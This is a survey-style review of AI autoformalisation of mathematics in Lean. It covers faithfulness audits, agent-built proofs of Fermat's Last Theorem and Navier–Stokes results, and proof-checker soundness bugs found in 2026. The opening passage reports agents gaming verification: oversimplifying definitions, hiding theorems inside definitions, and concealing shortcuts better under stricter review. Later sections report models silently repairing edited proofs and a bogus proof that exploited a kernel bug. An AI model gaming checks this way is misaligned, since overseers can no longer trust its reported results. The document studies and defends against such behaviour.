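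Agents also cheated. Most damagingly, they oversimplified the definition of a difficult object, such as a manifold, which affected every statement that used it. They could also hide a theorem inside a definition. For example, if a "good group" is defined as a group with the property that a theorem is supposed to establish, the theorem for good groups follows immediately from the definition. Rammal and colleagues searched the code for these patterns and told the reviewing agents to look for them, but found that stricter review led worker agents to hide their shortcuts better.

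Mathematicians who knew Lean reviewed one of the 26 formalisations and found most of it solid, except for the hardest results. The last two results depended on axioms that the agents had added. One of them also used a faulty definition of an eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, but the Lean definition omitted "nonzero". The zero vector satisfies the equation for every λ, so under the Lean definition every number would be an eigenvalue of every matrix.

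The reviewers also found places where the Lean version departed from the book and improved on it. For example, the book's version of a theorem by Kronecker is false, because it would make (3 + 4i)/5 a root of unity. The agents added the missing condition.

### An audit of code that compiles

Most large projects measure success by whether the code compiles without "sorry". *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which describes the formalisation of a probability textbook, treats this test and a short list of axioms as necessary but not sufficient. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) examine how much such measures miss. They audited the output of M2F, RepoProver and their own project, OpenMath, which covers part of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations.

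For each item, a language model checked whether the Lean statement implies the one in words, and whether the converse holds. If it found that both implications hold, the translation counted as faithful. If it found that only the first holds, the translation counted as stronger, which is acceptable. Otherwise the translation counted as divergent. A second test used back-translation, with a model from a different family as the judge.

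| Project | Items judged directly | Divergent, direct test | Divergent, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

OpenMath had the highest rate even though it had no "sorry" and no added axioms. Meek and colleagues suggest this is because Mathlib contains so little numerical analysis. That is plausible, but the projects also used different agents.

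Three kinds of divergence kept recurring in OpenMath:

- Missing parts. One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, and the Lean version defined only one.
- Added assumptions. A theorem gained a bound on the size of a matrix that the book does not require, so nobody can apply the Lean version without first proving the bound.
- Restricted parameters. The book proves a result for n × n matrices of every size. The agent proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7.

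Language models estimated these rates, which are probably somewhat too high. Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath items and agreed with all 10 acceptable verdicts but only 8 of the 10 divergent ones. If the same proportions held for all items, OpenMath's true rate would be about 34%. The judge also marked one theorem as divergent because the agent had dropped an unnecessary assumption, although under the audit's rule this makes the theorem stronger.

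The M2F figure is the hardest to interpret. For all but 30 of its items, the judge compared the Lean code with M2F's own English comments, because the released files do not include the textbook's wording. A divergence in those items could mean that either the comment or the code is wrong. The audit also covered many more items than the 875 that M2F's human reviewers had passed, so the two results do not contradict each other directly.

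The audit was too lenient in one respect. The judge compared each Lean declaration with the textbook's prose but did not see the project's own definitions, so a theorem about primes that used the faulty definition above would have looked faithful.

### Reading a theorem through its definitions

Two papers from October 2026 take the surrounding theory into account. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an exercise in a linear algebra textbook that says early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A standard benchmark had translated the exercise for complex numbers only. The exercise alone doesn't reveal the mistake, but any later theorem about real vector spaces that relied on the exercise could not use the translated version.

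The FaithAlign test gives a model the statement in both languages, together with the relevant passages and definitions. The model has to match corresponding phrases and mark each match as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.1% on the overall verdict, but it located every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A team can use such a judge to detect that something is wrong, but fixing only the defects it reports will often leave others behind.

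Experts had collected the relevant passages in advance, which is a large part of the work in a real project. When Feng and colleagues withheld the passages and chose cases that could not be settled without them, Astra identified only 28.2% of these cases as impossible to settle. For the rest, it usually gave a definite answer based on one assumed reading.

*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for the relevant definitions on the Lean side. The program starts from a theorem's statement and collects the definitions the statement uses, then the definitions those use, and so on until it reaches Mathlib. It ignores proofs because they cannot change what the theorem claims.

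Shen and colleagues tried their method on a collection of Lean projects that OpenAI published with its mathematics papers. In one project, the main theorem is stated only as "theorem main : MainStatement", so its entire content lies in other definitions. Of the 4,550 declarations that the theorem's file draws on, only 24 affect the theorem's meaning. The paper asserts that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, but none of the 24 declarations requires the shape to be two-dimensional. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes. In an exploratory test, Astra had access to the whole project and still reported a match. This is a single example, and Shen and colleagues have not yet measured their method's accuracy against human judgements.

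### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest Lean proof so far is of a theorem whose statement needs no new definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof assumes that a solution exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then reduces this form to a modular form of a kind that does not exist, so there is no solution.

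Stating these steps in Lean requires much mathematics that Mathlib lacked, such as the Jacobians of modular curves. Buzzard leads a human project to formalise the theorem, funded from 2024 to 2029. For now, the project assumes deep results known by the late 1980s and aims to derive the theorem from them.

In August 2026, Claude agents produced a complete proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts had failed. In those attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Code from the failed attempts still made up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

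The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, built with three collaborators. DAPLab, their Columbia lab, describes its central idea as one shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. This changed three things:

- Agents could see which statements were still open and what each one was needed for, so they no longer had to remember the state of the project.
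- Statements and proofs were in separate files. An agent could prove a theorem from the statements beneath it before anyone had proved those, and Lean did not have to recompile everything else.
- Each statement had a description in English, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again.

People occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. The agents had human work to build on, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and an earlier project.

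Before an agent tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another reviewer calculated that case and found a counterexample before any agent had started a proof.

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, which is several times the size of Mathlib. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team then recompiled everything as a single project, and outside checking tools accepted the result.

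Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He takes the proof's many layers as evidence that machine-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on. He also expects the same techniques to find errors in published mathematics, reduce referees' work and check proofs written by language models. He writes on Xena that he ran out of memory compiling the proof and declined to endorse the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

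The agents built on one another's work, but others will find it harder to do so. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files exactly duplicate another, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After a Lean upgrade, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. The proof also includes famous theorems only in restricted versions that cover what this argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formalisations of the general theorems.

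Those restrictions do not weaken the final result. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, all from Mathlib. The definitions of modular curves and other objects appear only in the proof, so an unusual or even wrong definition can at worst make the proof fail.

Smaller projects are already much cheaper. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

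### When a proof is evidence for the definitions

Stating the classification of finite simple groups in Lean requires many definitions that Mathlib lacks. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine its meaning.

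| Statement | Definitions needed beyond Mathlib | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | None | Yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | Yes |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines | No |

Buzzard treats the proof as the best evidence that Tau Ceti's definitions are correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of error. The classification states that every finite simple group is on a given list. Errors that remove a group from the list make the theorem false, so a proof rules out such errors. If Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described another group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and no proof could exist. This argument is strong and applies to all 26 sporadic groups.

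An error that adds something to B leaves the theorem true. If a definition of one of the infinite families also admitted groups that are not simple, the proof could still work. In the extreme case, a family that included every finite group would make the theorem trivial. Adding to the statement that every group on the list is simple would exclude such errors, but two sporadic groups could still have each other's names.

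The faulty definition of an eigenvector has the same two effects. It makes the claim "3 is an eigenvalue of this matrix" trivial, so a proof of it is no evidence that the definition is correct. It also makes the claim "3 is the only eigenvalue" false, so an agent that tried to prove it would get stuck and might discover the mistake.

An agent that gets stuck on a proof may change a definition the proof uses, as some did while building ATLAS. A proof is much weaker evidence that the definitions are correct if the prover was free to adjust them until the proof succeeded. The evidence is stronger if someone fixed the definitions in advance, or if many separate theorems depend on them.

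The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, has no proof that could provide evidence that its formal definitions are correct. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement that depends on over 10,000 lines of code, partly because Mathlib does not yet define the cycle class map, which assigns algebraic data to geometric shapes. Proving a known special case from these definitions, such as the one Solomon Lefschetz proved in the 1920s, would be one way to test them. Definitions of the sporadic groups can be tested more decisively, because no other finite simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic group. A proof that each defined group is simple and has the published number of elements would therefore show that it is the right one.

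## Whether a checked proof vouches for the written one

AI companies now often publish a new theorem both as a paper and as Lean code. If the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The paper's proof may still be wrong, because the Lean proof may use a different argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a cubic, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which gives p a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

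p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and then asserts that neither factor is negative. Both steps are false. At x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative for the values in question. Lean accepted this proof, as it should have, but that says nothing in favour of the written one.

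A model may also replace a correct argument. In another of their examples, the theorem is that for any symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. The written proof first changes the basis to make A diagonal. GPT-6 Astra skipped that step and wrote the total as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A, which is also valid.

The usual generate-and-check loop encourages changes to the written proof, because it accepts any valid proof of the theorem. A false step has no proof, so the model must replace it to complete the formal proof. This is useful when the goal is to prove theorems, as it was in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), in which Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced the use of informal proofs as guides. Their system turns an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps, which an automated prover fills. For that goal, a flawed informal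 proof is still useful if it leads to a valid formal one. The changes become a problem when someone uses the formal proof as evidence that the informal one was right.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it and finite energy throughout, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. This settles statements C and D of the official problem but leaves open whether a fluid with no force on it can do the same. Because the proof settles the version with a force, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes its claim to the prize as relying on a controversial loophole. An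 internal model found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found two places where the code proves something different from the paper. They do not dispute the blow-up theorem, which is proved, and they state that they make no claim about whether the paper is correct.

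The simpler one, Lemma 8.6, concerns a smooth function F with average 0 on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined). An operator N gives a function's rate of change in a fixed direction, and the lemma finds the function φ with average 0 for which Nφ = F. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The cited Lean theorem, and others like it in the code, require derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

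The reason lies in how each proof sums a series. We can write F as a sum of waves, one for each frequency k, where k is a pair of whole numbers.

- If the derivatives of F are bounded up to order m + 4, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4).
- Running N backwards divides each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|), which costs one power.
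- Taking m derivatives costs m more powers.

That leaves (1 + |k|)^−3, and the sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma that produces a series with the power −4, so it needs one more derivative of F.

The short calculation supports the paper's stronger bound, so this step looks right. The Lean code never establishes that bound, and the complete Lean proof evidently does not depend on it.

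The second mismatch is in a lemma showing that two solutions of the same equations have the same velocity. Both proofs estimate an effect of the pressure on a region of size R. Let B measure the difference between the two velocities near that region, A measure how steeply that difference varies there, and C be a constant.

| Version | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)] |
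| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)] |

The last terms agree once the paper's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but only the Lean bound contains A, and neither bound follows readily from the other. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, together with an inequality that introduces A. The model probably took this route because Lean requires a formal proof of the theorem, which a paper can just cite. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it covers every moment in the time interval rather than almost every moment.

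How much this matters depends on what the Lean code was supposed to check. OpenAI's repository describes it as formalising the "results presented in" the paper and in a companion paper on fluids without viscosity. The code fits that description if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it means every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues expect similar mismatches in the companion paper, but have not yet examined it in detail.

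GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in about three minutes, although the prompts identified the suspect passage. Confirming the mismatches by hand took much longer.

### What models do with an edited proof

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this behaviour on a larger scale. They made 2,637 small edits to mathematics problems and their written proofs, then had seven models translate the edited versions. Some edits changed a number, and some reversed a symbol, such as by changing ≤ to ≥. Others deleted the reason for a step but kept its conclusion.

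Suppose a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the edit changes the 14 to 16. A faithful translation contains 2x = 16, even though that step has no valid proof, while one that contains 2x = 14 has silently undone the edit. The table shows how often two of the models kept an edit on miniF2F, leaving out translations in which neither version appeared.

| Model | Number changed in proof | Number changed in statement | Symbol changed in proof | Symbol changed in statement |
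|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.1% | 22.8% | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 78.6% | 44.9% | 80.0% |

Two of the systems tested, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs. ProofFlow kept an average of 26.1% of the number and symbol edits in proofs, and the remaining five models kept 6.3%. Even ProofBridge usually restored the original. For example, it wrote 2² when translating an edited proof that included an instruction to rewrite 4 as 5².

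These figures probably overstate the models' tendency not to translate mistakes. The prompts asked for Lean that compiles, and a false step compiles only if the model leaves a "sorry" there or assumes the step. A model that can't produce a translation that is both faithful and compiles has some reason to favour compiling, because Lean checks that. Memorisation may also contribute, at least for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which usually restored the original even when the edit was in the theorem's statement.

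Results were similar when reasons were deleted from the written proofs. On miniF2F, the models supplied the missing argument in 57% to 86% of the translations that could be classified. This helps someone who wants the theorem proved, but it hides the gap from someone checking whether the author justified the step. The smallest model appeared best at leaving gaps visible, mainly because about two thirds of its "faithful" translations had an empty proof.

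Gui and colleagues found that rewording a correct proof changed how often models translated it correctly, although it should make no difference. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 1.2% of the miniF2F problems completely right with the original wording and 12.7% with one of the paraphrases, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. These comparisons used only one output per problem, so some of the variation is chance, but a smaller effect remained with eight outputs.

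None of the seven models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Stronger models might not do better, because a better prover is also better at repairing a broken proof, and GPT-6 Astra repaired the cubic easily.

### Whether faithful translation is impossible in general

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can solve this problem completely. Their argument uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks yes-or-no questions about whole numbers by how often "there is" and "for every" must alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check. It goes roughly as follows:

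1. A trustworthy translator always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a report that the text has none.
2. A text that refers to something nonexistent has no faithful translation.
3. Whether the thing exists can depend on a question at any level of the hierarchy.
4. The translator would therefore have to answer questions at every level, which no computer can do.

For the third premise, they imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and, for one of them, p, defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but n might not exist.

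It exists exactly when there is a number n for which the polynomial is nonzero for every choice of x₁ to x_k. No program can decide this for all polynomials with nine or more of the x variables, even if it has the answer to every halting problem. The proof relies on the result that, for any computer program, some polynomial equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The textbook's n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Adding more alternations of "there is" and "for every" to the definition gives an example at each higher level.

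Lean may not reveal the problem. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation p = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n does not exist. But one of Mathlib's functions for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. With that function, n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The mathematics here is fine, but the first two premises assume that a translator must do more than translation normally involves. A translator could write "n exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" for every polynomial on the list, without knowing whether n exists. (Bertrand Russell analysed phrases like "the present King of France" in this way in 1905.) If n does not exist, the Lean statement is false. Whoever tries to prove the statement then faces the hard question of whether n exists, as a mathematician would expect. If the textbook takes the existence of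 n for granted and does not assert it, the translator could list it as an explicit assumption, which the author could see and would have to justify.

A translator that may also answer "unclear, ask the author" escapes the theorem as well, because the first premise no longer applies.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to ordinary texts. The halting problem rules out a perfect finder of loop invariants for much the same reason, yet LORIS solved nearly all the programs in its test set. Human referees can't decide whether n exists for every polynomial either. In an ordinary paper, the author is expected to prove that an object exists if this is unclear. Both Navier–Stokes mismatches came from a loop that accepts any valid proof of the final theorem, not from an ambiguity of this kind.

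The practical evidence for distrusting current translators is stronger. Bastounis and colleagues quote complaints from Lean users about ATLAS, the library of 26 formalised textbooks and courses. For one book, the project reported formalising 56% of the target statements, but a reader who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. This is one reader's verdict on one book, but ATLAS had used AI reviewers to look for such errors.

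### Checking the written argument

A few systems try to check the written argument as well as the theorem. Jana and colleagues' AIProver has its agent compare the written proof with the Lean proof before it finishes. Every intermediate lemma in the written proof must appear in Lean with a matching statement, and the main Lean proof must use it in the same place. If the written proof uses induction or contradiction, the Lean proof must too. Lean's automation may finish a step only where the written proof also treats that step as routine. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code would fail this test at Lemma 8.6. The agent itself decides whether it has passed, which weakens the check.

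*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the written proof into small steps, picks out suspicious ones and translates each into Lean as a separate claim. It checks steps separately because, if a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that c follows from a confirms neither step. A language model scores how well the assumptions, the conclusion and the whole claim match the original, and Lean's result counts only if the score is high enough.

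The task was to find the first wrong step in a proof, or to recognise that the proof was correct. FaithSieve, using GPT-5.4, succeeded on 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. FaithSieve still misjudged more than one proof in seven in both sets, so it can't replace a referee.

Formalising every numbered result in a paper also catches errors that a Lean proof of the main theorems alone could miss. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that does this and shows the author which assumption in the paper each Lean hypothesis represents. In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of which was a main result.

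Errors can also be found when a model gets stuck. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol formalised almost all of its contents over eight days. On the second day, the model ran into gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed in two of the arguments. It repaired both the written arguments and the Lean proofs. In the cubic example, correcting the written proof would have been just as easy, but the request was only for Lean code.

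A written proof can also be hard to verify even when the Lean proof is complete. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced with Lean proofs in August 2026. No confirmed serious error in a main result remains in those assessments, but one reviewer asked for a major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because some passages were too compressed to check independently.

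Reviewers also make translation errors. An early audit reported a mistake in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, where a bar over a symbol marks the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to mean the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the paper, and the revised audit withdrew it.

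### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. Buzzard writes on Xena that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three came with Lean code.

The papers with Lean code are probably more reliable, but three withdrawals are weak evidence for that. Buzzard gives two figures for how many have code, "around 45%" of the papers (about 325) and 290 theorems, and does not reconcile them. On either figure, three errors scattered at random would all fall in papers without code roughly one time in five or six. If the same mistake ran through all three papers, the evidence is weaker still.

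The Lean code does not always cover a paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts around 38 of the 290 where the code does not even state it. Paper 194 announces a proof in all dimensions of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right but which is not the full conjecture, so a reader still depends on the written proof for the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

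The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating even the fully formalised results as finished. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Mathematicians develop their understanding by trying to refute a claim and finding out why they can't, and a Lean certificate gives them no practice at that. Someone who only wants to use a theorem can reasonably rely on the certificate, but adapting the proof to a new problem requires an argument they can follow, and if they take it from the paper, they will have to check it themselves.

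## What acceptance by a proof checker establishes

Friedman called reliance on a Lean certificate an appeal to authority. That authority consists of a few assumptions and programs, which anyone can inspect. In 2026, people using AI models found faults in several of these programs. That November, the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could yet explain in full.

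### What has to be trusted

People who look for soundness bugs try to get the kernel to accept a proof of False, a Lean statement that should have no proof, because any statement can be proved from False.

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem that somebody had in mind is true as long as five things hold:

- Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, proves nothing false.
- The kernel applies that logic correctly.
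- Any other axioms behind the theorem are true.
- The build, which turns the source files into the proof that the kernel checks, has not interfered with the result.
- The theorem that Lean checked is the one that was intended.

The logic is the least worrying of these. Of Lean's three standard axioms, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes related objects equal, so that 1/2 and 2/4 can be a single fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, picks an object from any type that contains at least one. Lean's manual describes all three as known to be consistent, but the proof of this is relative to set theory. It shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. The original proof was for an earlier version of Lean and did not directly cover some features of Lean 4.

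The build matters more when a machine wrote the code. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean compiles the file and provide most proof automation. But a metaprogram can also delete files, change how Lean reads the notation in a theorem, or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts from "malicious" ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Taking the same precautions with these proofs does not require believing that the model intends to deceive anyone. The chapter describes four checks of increasing strength.

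| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof | Everything the theorem imports is complete and honest |
| Axiom listing | Finds gaps and added axioms anywhere behind the theorem | The imported libraries are honest |
| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | The build did not damage the stored files or change how Lean reads the statement |
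| Comparator with several kernels | Finds deliberate deception, including a changed statement | The trusted statement is right, the sandbox is secure, and the kernels do not all share a fault |

Comparator starts from the trusted statement file described earlier. It builds the untrusted code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data so that no metaprogram can act on it afterwards. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks whether the theorem and every definition it uses match the trusted file, and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then passes the data to the kernels. Rute (2025) had asked for a tool of this kind on the Lean community's chat forum in May, and wanted people to treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug.

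### Axiom listings and native evaluation

A list of the axioms behind a theorem shows any gap left by "sorry" as sorryAx. Any other entry, apart from the three standard axioms, is either an axiom that somebody added or a sign of native evaluation.

An added axiom may be acceptable, for example if it states a published theorem that would be very hard to formalise, but the proof then establishes the result only if the axiom is true. Rute suggested in December 2025 that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, which is a sensible rule of thumb for claims by strangers.

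Native evaluation, the shortcut behind Lean's native_decide command, saves time. To prove that a certain 12-digit number is prime, for example, the kernel could try every possible divisor up to a million, but applying the definition of division each time would be slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the test into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then also depends on the compiler and on any faster, handwritten versions of functions that libraries supply. If a handwritten version and the function's logical definition disagree on even one input, a proof can use the two to derive a contradiction.

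Since version 4.29, Lean has given each computation run by native evaluation its own axiom, so a reader can see from a theorem's list of axioms which computations it relies on. Independent checkers cannot repeat these computations because they don't have Lean's compiler, which is a good reason for benchmarks such as Vero to reject native evaluation.

A listing that shows only the expected axioms does not protect against a faulty kernel, because a proof can exploit a kernel bug without using any extra axioms.

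### Soundness bugs of 2026

People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes. Earlier in 2026, people using Claude found seven in Rocq's kernel. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) describes a bug, possibly one of these seven, in the part of Rocq that checks that recursive definitions terminate. A recursive proof that never reaches a base case can prove anything, like an induction that assumes its own conclusion. The bug allowed a proof of False for which Rocq's own listing showed no assumptions. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed the bug.

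Lean's turn came in July. The table gives the main faults from its release notes, in order.

| Fixed in | Faulty component | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel: a check on one kind of definition | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kernel: nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda, an independent kernel |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel: its record of earlier equality tests | nanoda |
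| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel: its test of whether something is a statement | Probably lean4lean, another kernel, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Lean's runtime: memory management | Kernels that do not use the runtime, such as nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | GMP, an outside library for arithmetic | Kernels that do not use GMP |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Compiled code for cutting up strings | The axiom listing |

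Patrick Hulin found the fault that prompted the Lean 4.32.1 release with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already bypass the kernel's checks more directly.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which had been open for nearly a century. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it.

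skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a small proof of False and reported it. The team pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. The kernel had left out a check on nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of building it, as a list is either empty or an item followed by a list. It is nested if its definition passes it to another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.

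The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection if it ran only Lean's kernel, because the fault also affected exported proofs. The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. That copy handled nested types correctly but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited this bug as well as the one in Lean's kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan made his report. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof, but a few weeks earlier the latest versions of both kernels would have accepted it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

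Human suspicion was a further safeguard, since people scrutinise a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post about a wager, everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. One side of the wager is betting that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Such a proof would have a better chance if it were of a dull lemma than if it were about Collatz.

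The case led to a wider search for faults. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 10 August 2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them, including the Collatz fix, closed gaps that could let a false proof pass comparator unless comparator also ran an outside kernel such as nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean 4.33.1 fixed all three, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains them. In one, whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which expressions it had compared before. In another, the kernel could mistake a logical statement for something else and skip a safeguard that applies only to statements. The third was in Lean's runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Someone would have to build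 a proof deliberately to exploit any of these, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

The same release dealt with a source of error outside Lean. The kernel uses GMP for large whole numbers, and old versions of GMP have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of these versions.

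In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on native evaluation and did not involve the kernel. While trying out GPT-5.6 on code review, the company found that a low-level string function gave different answers in its logical definition and its compiled form. Native evaluation turned this disagreement into a contradiction. Blue check marks appeared beside the theorem, but the axiom listing included the extra axiom from native evaluation, so anyone who followed the manual would have noticed. According to Trail of Bits, the Lean team merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

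### Why models put more pressure on a checker

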